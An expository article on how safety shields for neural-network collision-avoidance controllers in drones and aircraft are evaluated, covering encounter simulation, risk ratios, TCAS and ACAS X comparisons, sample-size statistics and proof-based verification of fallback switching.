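# Evaluating safety shields for learned collision-avoidance controllers in multi-aircraft encounters

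## What a safety shield is and how encounters are simulated

Aircraft collision avoidance means detecting that another aircraft is on a dangerous course and manoeuvring out of its way, usually with less than a minute to spare. On airliners, certified equipment detects the threat and tells the pilots what to do. Large numbers of delivery drones and air taxis may have to share a small area of low-altitude airspace, often with no pilot on board, and researchers have begun to train controllers for them by trial and error in simulation. A controller trained this way is called a learned policy. It is usually a neural network, and it chooses an aircraft's manoeuvre based on what it observes.

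A learned policy can do very well in simulation, but engineers struggle to rule out a bad response to traffic arrangements that never came up in training. One remedy is a safety shield, a simpler mechanism that checks the learned policy while it runs and changes its action or input when danger is predicted. Researchers mostly test shields in simulated encounters, which are stretches of flight in which two or more aircraft come close enough to need collision avoidance. The aircraft under study is the ownship, and any other aircraft that comes near it is an intruder.

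### What the learned policy takes in and puts out

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, use a typical policy for small package-delivery drones. (UAS means unmanned aircraft systems, and GNSS means satellite navigation systems such as GPS.) Each drone follows a fixed route and can change only its speed. Once a second, the policy receives the drone's own position, heading, speed, remaining distance and last command, along with the positions, headings and speeds that nearby drones broadcast by radio. It then selects a command to slow down by 2.57 m/s (5 knots), hold speed, or speed up by the same amount. The drones cruise at 20 m/s and can fly at speeds from 7.5 to 36 m/s.

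The training method comes from Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*. Every drone in the simulation runs a copy of the same network, which handles up to five intruders within 500 m. After each command the drone receives a score. An intruder within 500 m lowers the score by up to 0.1 points as the gap closes, and one within 100 m lowers it by a further full point. Changing speed also lowers it slightly. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network over two million steps to improve its score. The network has no built-in rules such as "give way to traffic from the right", so any caution it shows was learned from the scores.

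### Three ways to build a shield

The idea predates its use with neural networks, and aerospace engineers call it run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, open with a rescue from May 2016. A student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 ft to under 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted the impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The system did not depend on who or what was flying the jet. Hobbs and colleagues see this independence as a large part of the appeal, because engineers can verify the small mechanism once and then change the main controller without repeating the verification.

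*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety shield into a monitor that tests the proposed action against a safety condition, a simple, trusted fallback controller that can keep the aircraft safe, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when the action fails the test.

The safety condition is hard to write because it must exclude states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, even if the aircraft are still far enough apart. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 m apart. A wingman just over 30 m away and closing fast still satisfies the rule but will break it whatever the pilot does next. Whether a violation can be avoided depends on how hard the aircraft can turn, climb or brake.

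The simplest design gives the fallback controller full control. A natural rule is to simulate the learned policy some way ahead and switch if the simulated path becomes unsafe. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show by counterexample that this rule can fail because, with inertia and delay, the fallback controller may take over too late to recover. Switching earlier, while recovery is still certain, fixes this, but it also takes control from the learned policy in many moments when it would have done no harm.

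An action filter interferes less because it replaces only unsafe actions, usually with the closest allowed one. Zongo and Wei's version predicts where the ownship and the intruder would be one second after each of the three speed commands. It scores each outcome with a control barrier function, which is a function of the state that stays non-negative while the state is safe. Here the function is a single margin that grows with the distance between the aircraft and shrinks with closing speed. A command passes if it reduces the margin by no more than a fifth in that second. The filter then takes the passing command nearest to the policy's choice or, if none passes, the command that leaves the most margin.

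A method closely related to safety shields has been flown on a real aircraft. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blended a pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre on a modified F-16, giving the backup more weight as the jet neared a g-load, altitude or geofence limit. The jet stayed within these limits in all fourteen test scenarios, even when the pilot tried to break them. None of the limits concerned other traffic.

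An observation filter changes the policy's input and leaves the choice of action to the policy. Zongo and Wei built theirs for cities, where tall buildings can cause satellite positioning errors of tens of metres. Given a bound on the error, the filter computes the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the broadcasts, with each intruder nearer and closing faster than reported, and passes it to the policy. Safety then depends on the policy reacting sensibly to an intruder that appears closer than it is. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that this design provides no guarantee of its own, whereas an action filter can.

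The word "shield" also covers a design that acts before the learner chooses an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one shield that replaces an unsafe action after the learner chooses it and another that gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from.

### How close is too close

Aviation has several separation standards, and the widest of the usual ones is well clear. A pilot on board judges it by eye, but a drone needs numerical thresholds. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) gives the definition for cooperative aircraft en route. They lose well clear when they are simultaneously on course to pass within 4,000 ft horizontally, about 35 seconds or less from passing, and within 450 ft vertically. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) drops the time element and counts a loss when aircraft are inside the horizontal and vertical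 thresholds at the same time.

The next layer is loss of separation, a breach of the spacing that the rules or the study require. The narrowest layer is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), which for crewed aircraft means a pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. A US study group derived those distances in 1969 from some 4,500 near misses of the previous year, using pilots' own estimates of how close the aircraft came (*Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation*, 2023).

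An NMAC is a convenient stand-in for a collision because a simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten.

Studies set all these distances differently. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), which deals with air taxis, uses 500 m for well clear, 150 m for an NMAC and 10 m for a collision. Zongo and Wei set the NMAC distance at 100 m. The order of the layers can also be reversed. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) sets loss of separation at 5 nautical miles, far outside the well-clear distance.

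### TCAS and ACAS X

Any new system is compared with the one on airliners, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It went into wide use in the mid-1990s, and the United States requires it on turbine aircraft with more than 30 seats. Katz and colleagues describe its logic as a large set of hand-written rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, estimates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be, and if necessary instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

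Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table. Before any flight, an optimisation program works backwards from collision states and computes a penalty for every available advisory in every state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest penalty. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. The versions for unmanned aircraft and rotorcraft can also command turns.

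Both systems act in the final minute. The drone policy above acts earlier, at the stage where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart today. Katz and colleagues report that speed changes bring little benefit in the last moments before a collision and may be more useful earlier. Aziz and Wei assume that TCAS or ACAS X will step in if their speed advisories fail. A comparison between a learned speed policy and ACAS X therefore has to account for the different amounts of time they have to act.

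### One simulated encounter

Most of the drone studies here run in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (2025) explains that a plain text file lists each aircraft with its route and take-off time. BlueSky reports the state of the traffic and accepts commands at every step. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) instead uses BluebirdDT, which has a simplified physical model of aircraft performance. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) lists JSBSim and FlightGear for simulating in finer detail how an aircraft responds to its controls.

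Zongo and Wei use BlueSky to simulate drones flying routes of about 10 km that cross and later merge. They run 100 episodes for each shield setting, with about 65 drones per episode. Encounters arise wherever the drones happen to bunch together.

In an invented encounter at the crossing, using Zongo and Wei's constants, the ownship flies east at 20 m/s and is 300 m from the crossing point. An intruder flies north towards the same point at the same speed, from 320 m away. The aircraft are 439 m apart, and if neither changes speed, they will pass about 14 m from each other in about 15 seconds.

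The intruder is inside the 500 m sensing range, so its broadcast goes into the ownship's input. The ownship's broadcast also goes into the intruder's input, because every drone runs the policy with itself as the ownship. Suppose the ownship's copy outputs "speed up" and the intruder's copy outputs "slow down". After three seconds, their speeds would be 27.7 and 12.3 m/s, and if they then held those speeds, they would pass about 160 m apart, which is outside the 100 m limit.

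Suppose the shield is an action filter that treats the broadcasts as accurate and uses Zongo and Wei's suggested weight of 5 seconds on closing speed. Speeding up would use 20.5 per cent of the ownship's margin in the next second, just over the permitted fifth, while holding speed would use 16.6 per cent. The filter therefore changes "speed up" to "hold", while the intruder's own filter allows "slow down". The ownship's filter, which checks only one second ahead, has blocked half of a plan that needed three seconds.

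An observation filter would have altered the policy's input instead of its command. At a setting that Zongo and Wei found to work well, it shifts each drone's position in the input 42 m towards the other along both the east–west and north–south axes. The policy would have received input showing the intruder 320 m away instead of 439 m, and closing a little faster.

The simulator then moves both drones forward by one second. Studies of this kind use very simple equations, in which each drone advances along its route by speed times time, plus any drift from wind. With the action filter in place, the drones are now 412 m apart. The simulator records this distance, the new positions become the next observation, and the loop repeats.

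The rules for ending an episode affect the NMAC count. Aziz and Wei's drones can hover, so two of them could wait for each other indefinitely, but the training environment removes any aircraft that runs more than 20 minutes behind schedule. It also removes both aircraft in an NMAC, so they cannot have another or obstruct the traffic behind them. At the end of the episode, the number of NMACs and the smallest separation are calculated from the log.

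### Why the results are hard to read

Failures are rare, so measuring their rate takes many simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues note that if a near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a probability of one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of encounters. The drone studies have far higher NMAC rates but still record too few events for reliable estimates. Zongo and Wei's policy had 0.02 NMACs per episode with accurate navigation and no shield, or about two over 100 episodes.

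The aircraft also react to one another. Once the ownship in the example holds its speed, the intruder and any drone following behind receive different inputs at the next step. Running the same start with and without the shield soon produces two different encounters, so a researcher cannot tell what the shield prevented just by comparing them second by second.

Zongo and Wei's policy learned without a shield, and every correction puts it in a situation that its own choices would not have produced. Hobbs and colleagues value a shield's independence from the main controller, and they argue that its guarantee holds for any main controller as long as the shield's model of the aircraft is accurate. But a shield without such a guarantee may not prevent the same number of NMACs with every policy.

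Researchers offer three kinds of evidence. Some count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) over many encounters and report the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Some prove that the shield prevents all collisions under a stated model of the aircraft. Others search for failures, often with adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning program looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in an NMAC.

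The evidence is in dispute on three questions. The first is whether protection between two aircraft extends to many. The mandatory tests in a US standard for detect-and-avoid systems involve only two aircraft, and *Comparing the Performance of Traffic Coordination Methods for Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2021) found that four aircraft could violate the required spacing even with algorithms that meet the standard. The second is how to interpret the intervention rate, which is the share of decisions in which the shield changes what the policy would have done. A low rate could come from a good policy or from a shield that misses danger. The third is whether results from one aircraft model apply to another that turns, climbs or brakes differently.

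## Judging a shield by statistics over many encounters

Before airlines fit a new collision-avoidance system, its developers have to show how often it would fail in realistic traffic. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the technical standards. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe how a design team brings simulated safety and alerting results to these organisations' committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers until the members agree. On this view, a system is judged by its measured risk over a large set of encounters that represents real traffic.

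Counting failures is practical because it works the same way whatever is inside the system. Engineers can run the hand-written rules of TCAS, the computed table of ACAS X, and a neural network with its shield through the same encounters. Mid-air collisions are too rare for accident records to replace these tests. Jet transports fly more than 75 million hours a year, and Katz and colleagues put their mid-air collision rate at about one in 650 million hours, which implies an average of nearly nine years between collisions worldwide.

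The method has a good record. According to simulation estimates in the same review, TCAS cuts the risk of collision about 8-fold when one of two aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold when both carry it and both crews follow its instructions. Between 1970 and 2025, jet flight hours grew eightfold while the collision rate fell nearly a hundredfold. Radar, procedures and training also improved over those years, so TCAS accounts for only part of that fall.

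### From radar tracks to encounter sets

An encounter model is a probability distribution over the ways in which aircraft come close to each other. Its builders extract variables such as altitude, speed, heading and climb rate from the close passes in recorded radar tracks. They then fit Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of some variables depend on the values of others. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so a model that drew speed and altitude independently would produce unrealistic encounters. One network generates the starting conditions, and another moves both aircraft forward step by step. A computer can sample millions of encounters from the model.

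*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) mentions an American model fitted to 5.8 million encounters from 180 radars over 90 days. For Europe, the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) by EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, uses a model called CREME, built from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. Where the radar had recorded a TCAS instruction, EUROCONTROL's analysts removed the crew's response from the track before fitting the model. Otherwise the flights "without a system" would already have included help from TCAS, making any new system look less useful than it was.

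Modellers call an encounter correlated when air traffic control is talking to at least one of the aircraft. The controller's instructions link the two flight paths, so the model has to generate them together. In an uncorrelated encounter, both pilots fly by eye without a controller coordinating them, so the model can generate each path separately and then combine them.

No single encounter set covers every phase of flight or type of aircraft, so evaluators use several. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) lists three that developers had already used on versions of ACAS X. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, names the European sets.

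| Set | Encounters | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | Two fixed-wing aircraft cruising, correlated | Safety |
| OpSuit | Two rotorcraft cruising, uncorrelated, with misses of up to 10,000 ft horizontally and 2,000 ft vertically | Alert rates |
| Hovering | A hovering rotorcraft and a fixed-wing intruder | Safety |
| AVAL and CREME-S | Two aircraft on a close course in European airspace | Safety |
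| SA01 | Geometries like that of the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany | Safety |
| PASS | Wider passes that could still set off an alert | Disruption to pilots and controllers |

The safety sets in this table contain no encounters among three or more aircraft because the models generate only pairs of aircraft. EUROCONTROL's criteria include a risk ratio for multi-aircraft encounters, but as a second priority. That ranking is reasonable for airliners, which seldom meet two intruders at once, but poorly suited to 65 drones on crossing routes. Researchers who want dense traffic have to construct it themselves.

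The encounters in a set need not be as common there as they are in the sky. Evaluators often want extra copies of rare, difficult geometries, and they correct for this with weights. If *w* is the weight of an encounter, the risk ratio is

risk ratio = Σ *w* · P(NMAC with the system) ÷ Σ *w* · P(NMAC without the system),

where both sums run over the same encounters. Suppose half of a set consists of straight crossings and half of climbing turns, and 2 per cent of each end in an NMAC without the system. With the system, 0.1 per cent of the crossings and 1 per cent of the climbing turns do. Unweighted, the risk ratio is 1.1 ÷ 4, or about 0.28. If crossings make up nine-tenths of real encounters, the weighted ratio is 0.19 ÷ 2, or about 0.10. The system is the same in both calculations.

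Real encounter sets also differ in this way. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated TCAS version 7.1, it found lower risk ratios with its new American encounter model than with the latest European one, but a higher overall rate of NMACs. The American model had one encounter per 61 flight hours, compared with one per 432 hours in the European studies. A risk ratio therefore depends on both the system and the encounter set.

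There is less data for new kinds of aircraft. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues mention models of small drones built partly from maps of infrastructure, and say that designers must rely on expert judgement where they lack traffic data, as with air taxis. In the BlueSky studies of drones, the researchers chose the routes and traffic density that produced the encounters. The resulting counts are as real as those for airliners, but whether they represent future traffic depends on those choices.

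### Unresolved and induced collisions

To get a risk ratio, an evaluator simulates each encounter twice from the same starting conditions and planned paths, once with the system off and once with it on. Suppose that out of 10,000 equally weighted encounters, 200 end in an NMAC with the system off and 30 with it on.

Replaying the same encounters shows where those 30 came from. In 22 of them the aircraft had an NMAC with the system off as well, so the system failed to resolve the danger. The other 8 were harmless with the system off, and the system's own manoeuvre brought the aircraft together. These are induced NMACs. The calculation is

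30 ÷ 200 = 22 ÷ 200 + 8 ÷ 200, or 0.15 = 0.11 + 0.04.

The system prevented 178 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and induced 8. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, say that analysts usually pay more attention to induced NMACs than to unresolved ones. In an induced NMAC, the aircraft would have been safe if the system had done nothing.

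International rules set targets for the total risk ratio. According to Katz and colleagues' 2022 study, a system equivalent to TCAS must reach 0.18 against intruders without such a system and 0.04 against intruders that have one. The invented system would meet the 0.18 target but miss the 0.04 target by a wide margin.

The induced part depends heavily on which harmless encounters are in the set. If it contains only passes that just miss being NMACs, a small manoeuvre can easily turn one into an NMAC. If it contains mostly wide passes, induced NMACs almost disappear. Stroeve (2023) makes this point and concludes that a meaningful figure needs realistic proportions of near and wide passes.

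An encounter set built like the safety version of CREME would undercount the NMACs induced by a shield that changes speed. In every encounter in that version, the aircraft pass within 500 ft of each other horizontally, which suits systems that tell pilots to climb or descend. But a drone that slows down might turn a 1,000 ft horizontal miss into an NMAC, and the set would contain no such encounter.

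### Why a shield needs four runs

Comparing encounters with the whole system on and off does not show how much the learned policy and its shield each contributed. Four runs over the same encounters can separate their effects: no avoidance, the policy alone, the fallback controller alone, and the policy with its shield. Suppose the runs give these results for the 10,000 encounters above.

| Run | NMACs | Risk ratio |
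|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 200 | 1.00 |
| Policy alone | 60 | 0.30 |
| Fallback alone | 34 | 0.17 |
| Policy with shield | 30 | 0.15 |

The shield halves the policy's near mid-air collisions (NMACs). But the fallback controller does almost as well without the policy, so the policy would need another advantage, such as shorter delays, to justify its use. Without the fallback run, readers might credit the neural network with safety that a few lines of simple code provided. They also need the policy-alone run to tell whether the shield improved safety or the policy was already safe.

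Comparing the runs with and without the shield also shows how many NMACs the shield itself induced. If 24 of the 30 NMACs that remain with the shield also happen with the policy alone, the shield prevented 36 and induced 6. The earlier figure of 8 induced NMACs came from comparing the whole system with no avoidance at all, so a study should state which baseline run it used to count induced NMACs.

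Some action filters, such as Zongo and Wei's, have no separate fallback controller. An evaluator could still approximate the fallback run by replacing the policy with one that always holds speed, so that any avoidance comes from the filter.

In a 2022 study of speed changes, Katz and colleagues tested separate sets of instructions for climbing or descending, for turning and for changing speed, alone and in combination. The probability of an NMAC was 30.1 in 10,000 with no response, 13.2 with speed changes alone, 0.81 with turns alone and 0.21 with climbs or descents alone. Combining turns with climbs or descents reduced it to 0.17, and adding speed changes reduced it only slightly further, to 0.14.

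On the LLCEM set, the speed logic alone had risk ratios 6 to 69 times those of the other two. This matters for the drone policies, which can change only speed. Acting earlier than ACAS X should help them, but not in a head-on encounter at the same altitude, where slowing down can only delay the collision.

### Alerts, reversals and crossings

A system could achieve a very low risk ratio by ordering a manoeuvre whenever another aircraft appeared, so evaluators also measure disruption. They track how often a system issues instructions (the alert rate), especially in encounters that were never dangerous. A reversal is an instruction that contradicts the one before it, such as "climb" followed by "descend". An altitude crossing is an instruction to climb or descend through the intruder's altitude before the aircraft pass. Pilots find reversals confusing and are reluctant to fly towards the other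 aircraft's level, so reversals and crossings should both be rare.

Holland and colleagues compared the safety of ACAS X and TCAS using millions of encounters from an American model. They compared disruption by replaying more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters recorded around busy American airports.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| Unresolved part | 1.90% | 0.67% |
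| Induced part | 1.62% | 0.81% |

The two TCAS parts add up to 3.52 per cent instead of 3.60. The unresolved figure is probably a misprint for about 1.97, which would fit the 66 per cent improvement printed beside it. ACAS X also issued 28 per cent fewer disruptive climb and descend instructions and 53 per cent fewer crossings. It cut reversals by 65 or 68 per cent and alerts by 50 or 59 per cent, as different passages give different figures. It was worse on one measure, telling pilots to strengthen an earlier manoeuvre 6 per cent more often.

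The development of ACAS X is a good argument for the companion measures. The developers went through nine versions in fifteen months, and all nine had a substantially lower risk ratio than TCAS. The first version would therefore have passed on risk ratio alone, but it had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times within 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

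EUROCONTROL later compared a newer version, ACAS Xa, with TCAS over simulated European encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The safety benefit was smaller than in the American results, at 16 to 24 per cent when all pilots followed their instructions and about 47 per cent when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa issued about 60 per cent fewer instructions. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The American and European results used different encounter sets and different versions of the logic, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to either difference alone.

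For a drone shield, the nearest equivalent of the alert rate is the intervention rate, which has its own problems. Reversals have a more direct equivalent. A shield that switches between "slow down" and "speed up" every second wastes time in which a steady speed change could have built up separation.

### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a shielded policy flies 100 episodes without an NMAC. If the true chance of an NMAC were 3 per cent per episode, the probability of 100 episodes without one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 0.03 per episode. Stroeve's 2023 study uses the general form of this rule, in which the 95 per cent interval after *N* runs without an NMAC is 0 to 3/*N*.

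The limit of 0.03 is above the 0.02 NMACs per episode of Zongo and Wei's unshielded policy, so a shield with no NMACs in 100 episodes might be no better than the policy alone. Showing at the same confidence that a shield had cut the rate to 0.002, a tenth of the policy's, would take about 1,500 episodes without an NMAC.

When the count is not zero, the usual 95% interval for a rate *p* over *N* independent runs is *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For the 30 NMACs in 10,000 encounters, the interval is 19 to 41 NMACs. Taking the 200 NMACs without the system as fixed, the risk ratio could be from about 0.10 to 0.20, so 10,000 encounters are too few to show whether a system with an estimated ratio of 0.15 meets the 0.18 target. Validation studies typically use 100,000 to a million encounters for each altitude layer and combination of equipment.

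The formula is unreliable for very small counts. For two bad episodes in 100, it gives a lower limit below zero, whereas an exact calculation gives a range from 0.2 to 7 per cent. Where one episode contains several NMACs, counting bad episodes is safer than counting NMACs, because a single traffic jam can produce a cluster of NMACs that are not independent.

Suppose the unshielded policy has two bad episodes in 100 and the shielded policy has none. If the shield made no difference, each bad episode would be equally likely to occur in either run, and both would occur in the unshielded run a quarter of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the shield helps. A split of five to none would happen by chance one time in 32, but a test that allows for the shield making things worse doubles this to one in 16. Under that test, if the shielded run has no bad episodes, the unshielded run needs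 at least six for the difference to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Testing a policy with and without its shield on the same encounters makes a difference easier to detect. Suppose a policy has 40 NMACs in 10,000 encounters without its shield and 30 with it. If the two runs used separate encounters, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 28 per cent of the time. If they used the same encounters and 28 ended in an NMAC both times, then 12 NMACs occurred only without the shield and 2 only with it. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.3 per cent of the time. The appendix on statistical significance in EUROCONTROL's report covers such matched pairs. Matching helps less in dense traffic, where the shield's first correction soon changes every later encounter.

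Evaluators can also use importance sampling, which saves effort by sampling dangerous encounters more often and giving each one less weight. This only works if they predict well which encounters are dangerous. Otherwise, a few heavily weighted encounters decide the result. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that random sampling may still need a very large number of runs to reach a failure, so they search for failures directly.

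### Stroeve's objection

Simulating more encounters reduces sampling error but not errors in the simulation itself. In a typical validation run, the simulator runs each encounter once with exact sensor readings. The simulated pilot responds to the first instruction after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds. Analysts add altimeter error afterwards by spreading each vertical miss distance over a bell curve. They account for pilots who ignore instructions by mixing in runs where one of the two crews does not respond, which leaves out encounters where neither crew responds.

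Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre argues that these shortcuts give wrong answers. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, he explains that a small altimeter error can change the instruction, whereas adding the error afterwards assumes that it only shifts the miss distance a little. His 2023 study includes an encounter in which one crew followed TCAS and the other did not respond. In one run, the responding aircraft levelled off and climbed, and the two passed 1,380 ft apart vertically. In another, with slightly different sensor errors, TCAS told it to descend faster, and they passed 53 ft apart.

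To measure the effect, Stroeve simulated sets of 50,000 encounters 20 times each with random errors. In encounters with horizontal turns only, the NMAC probability for ACAS Xa was 63 per cent higher than with the usual shortcut, and for TCAS it was 5.6 per cent higher. The ACAS Xa increase was only from about 40 to 66 NMACs per million runs, while TCAS had about 2,070 in the same encounters, so ACAS Xa remained far safer there.

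Pilot response affected NMAC probability more than sensors did. Stroeve cites an analysis of American radar data in which crews followed only 62 per cent of initial climb and descend instructions. He modelled crews that ignored 10 per cent of initial instructions and never changed their decision afterwards, so neither crew responded in 1 per cent of encounters. NMAC probabilities then rose to between 1 and 2 per cent, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for crews that always followed the standard response. The difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa was small by comparison.

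The ranking of ACAS Xa and TCAS could even reverse between types of encounter. When only one crew responded, in encounters with both turns and changes in climb rate, 4.0 per cent ended in an NMAC with ACAS Xa and 3.3 per cent with TCAS. In Stroeve's straight encounters with one passive crew, ACAS Xa had 53 per cent fewer NMACs than TCAS. His results are compatible with EUROCONTROL's finding that ACAS Xa is about 47 per cent better when one pilot does not respond, because his sets do not reflect how common each type of encounter is. He notes that straight paths are far more common than aircraft turning while they level off. The overall comparison therefore depends heavily on how the encounter types are weighted.

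A deeper part of the objection is that the developers of ACAS X adjusted its penalties after each round of simulation, so any simplification in the simulator could have shaped the finished system. Stroeve suspects that this explains why ACAS Xa is more sensitive than TCAS to altimeter errors. He proposes basing approval on different models from those used in design. A learned policy is more exposed to this problem because it gets all its experience from a simulator. If researchers test it in the same simulator, with the same aircraft behaviour and sensor errors, a good score may show little about how it would perform elsewhere.

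A risk ratio would also count an encounter as a success if the aircraft avoided an NMAC but never managed to pass each other. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, saw this behaviour when they simulated ACAS Xu, the ACAS X version for larger unmanned aircraft. In some geometries, the aircraft kept turning away and back again.

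Part of the objection does not apply to autonomous drones, because they have no pilot, and pilots were the largest source of variation in Stroeve's results. But sensor error still matters. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, added realistic position and velocity errors to drone broadcasts and found that the chance of detecting a conflict could fall below 50 per cent. An evaluation that gives the shield perfect positions would miss this effect.

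The statistical method can address much of the criticism, because evaluators can add random errors to the simulation and still count NMACs. EUROCONTROL's 2022 validation ran its safety encounters with and without surveillance noise, using a simulation tool that Stroeve's institute helped build. Stroeve himself wants encounter models based on radar data to keep their central role, and he draws no final conclusion about whether ACAS Xa is better than TCAS.

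Flight tests provide a check on simulation results. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters during the development of ACAS Xa, and the developers used the data to correct their simulation tools. Airline pilots later flew with the system for nine months across the United States, which led to changes in its alerts and tracking. Testing continues for unmanned aircraft. In April 2026, AVweb reported that Reliable Robotics had completed flight tests for the US Federal Aviation Administration of a detect-and-avoid system built around ACAS X. The company flew scripted encounters around Hollister Municipal Airport in California and gave the data to two RTCA committees for future standards.

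Scripted flights like these are few and keep the aircraft safely apart, so they cannot measure an NMAC rate. They can show whether the simulator's sensor errors, delays and alert timings, the parts of the simulation that Stroeve disputes, match those in the air.

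## Judging a shield by proof

A risk ratio depends on which encounters an evaluator simulates and how they are weighted. Control theorists and run-time assurance engineers want evidence that does not depend on this choice. They model the aircraft and prove that no behaviour the model allows can end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Proving this about a large neural network is still infeasible in most cases, so they prove it about the shield, which is small enough to analyse. In their view, simulation is mainly for checking whether the proof's assumptions hold.

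### Why verify the shield and not the network

Software on an aircraft must do what its requirements state and nothing else. To check for unintended behaviour, engineers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, since code that no test reaches might do something the requirements don't state. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that this fails for a neural network because tests can easily exercise the whole network without revealing unintended behaviour, and because no single neuron or line of code corresponds to a requirement.

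Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, add that conventional verification would take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. They propose putting an action filter between the network and the aircraft and verifying the filter, which greatly reduces what an applicant has to show about the network. They found two criteria in the US military's airworthiness handbook that a complex network could hardly meet by itself, and built an argument for each from the filter's proof. These arguments cover only the hazards that the filter guards against, so proof that a filter keeps two aircraft apart is no evidence that the network will avoid the ground.

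The civil standard F3269 takes the same approach. ASTM International, a standards body, issued it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft with "complex functions" such as neural networks, and updated it in 2021. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the goal as a monitor good enough for the US Federal Aviation Administration to let a company change the network without recertifying the aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certification.

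The best argument for proof is that random simulation can miss failures that are easy to find by other means. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran 150 million random encounters in which the two aircraft were converging in altitude. About seven ended in an NMAC, all with the ownship flying at 343 ft/s or less. A method that worked backwards from the collision found an NMAC with the ownship flying at 964 ft/s.

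For airliners, it is reasonable to use encounter statistics to discount such a rare failure, because radar has recorded their traffic for decades. The case for discounting it is much weaker for delivery drones and air taxis, because nobody yet knows which encounters will be common. A proof needs no traffic data, so it is most useful where the data are poorest.

The approach depends on the shield being simpler to verify than the network. Cofer's 2020 slides list this requirement as a potential problem. The problem is less serious for collision avoidance, where a shield can work from a few positions and speeds, than for a network that steers by camera.

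### Switching to a fallback in time

Miller and colleagues showed that a monitor can switch to the fallback controller too late if it checks only the learned policy's predicted path for danger.

Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s is catching up with another flying the same route at 7.5 m/s, and any gap below 100 m counts as an NMAC. The fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs five seconds to match the other drone's speed, and the gap shrinks by 31 m in that time. The monitor runs once a second and simulates the learned policy two seconds ahead.

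At a gap of 137 m, the simulated gap after two seconds at constant speed is 112 m, so the monitor lets the policy continue. One second later the gap is 124.5 m and the simulated gap is 99.5 m, so the monitor hands over to the fallback. The fallback brakes perfectly, but the drones end up 93 m apart even though every component worked as designed.

The monitor should have checked whether the fallback could still succeed one second later. The fallback needs a gap of at least

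100 + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the closing speed and *a* is the braking rate. Here that is 131 m. At 137 m the next gap would be 124.5 m, which is too small, so the monitor would hand over at once and the drones would end up 106 m apart.

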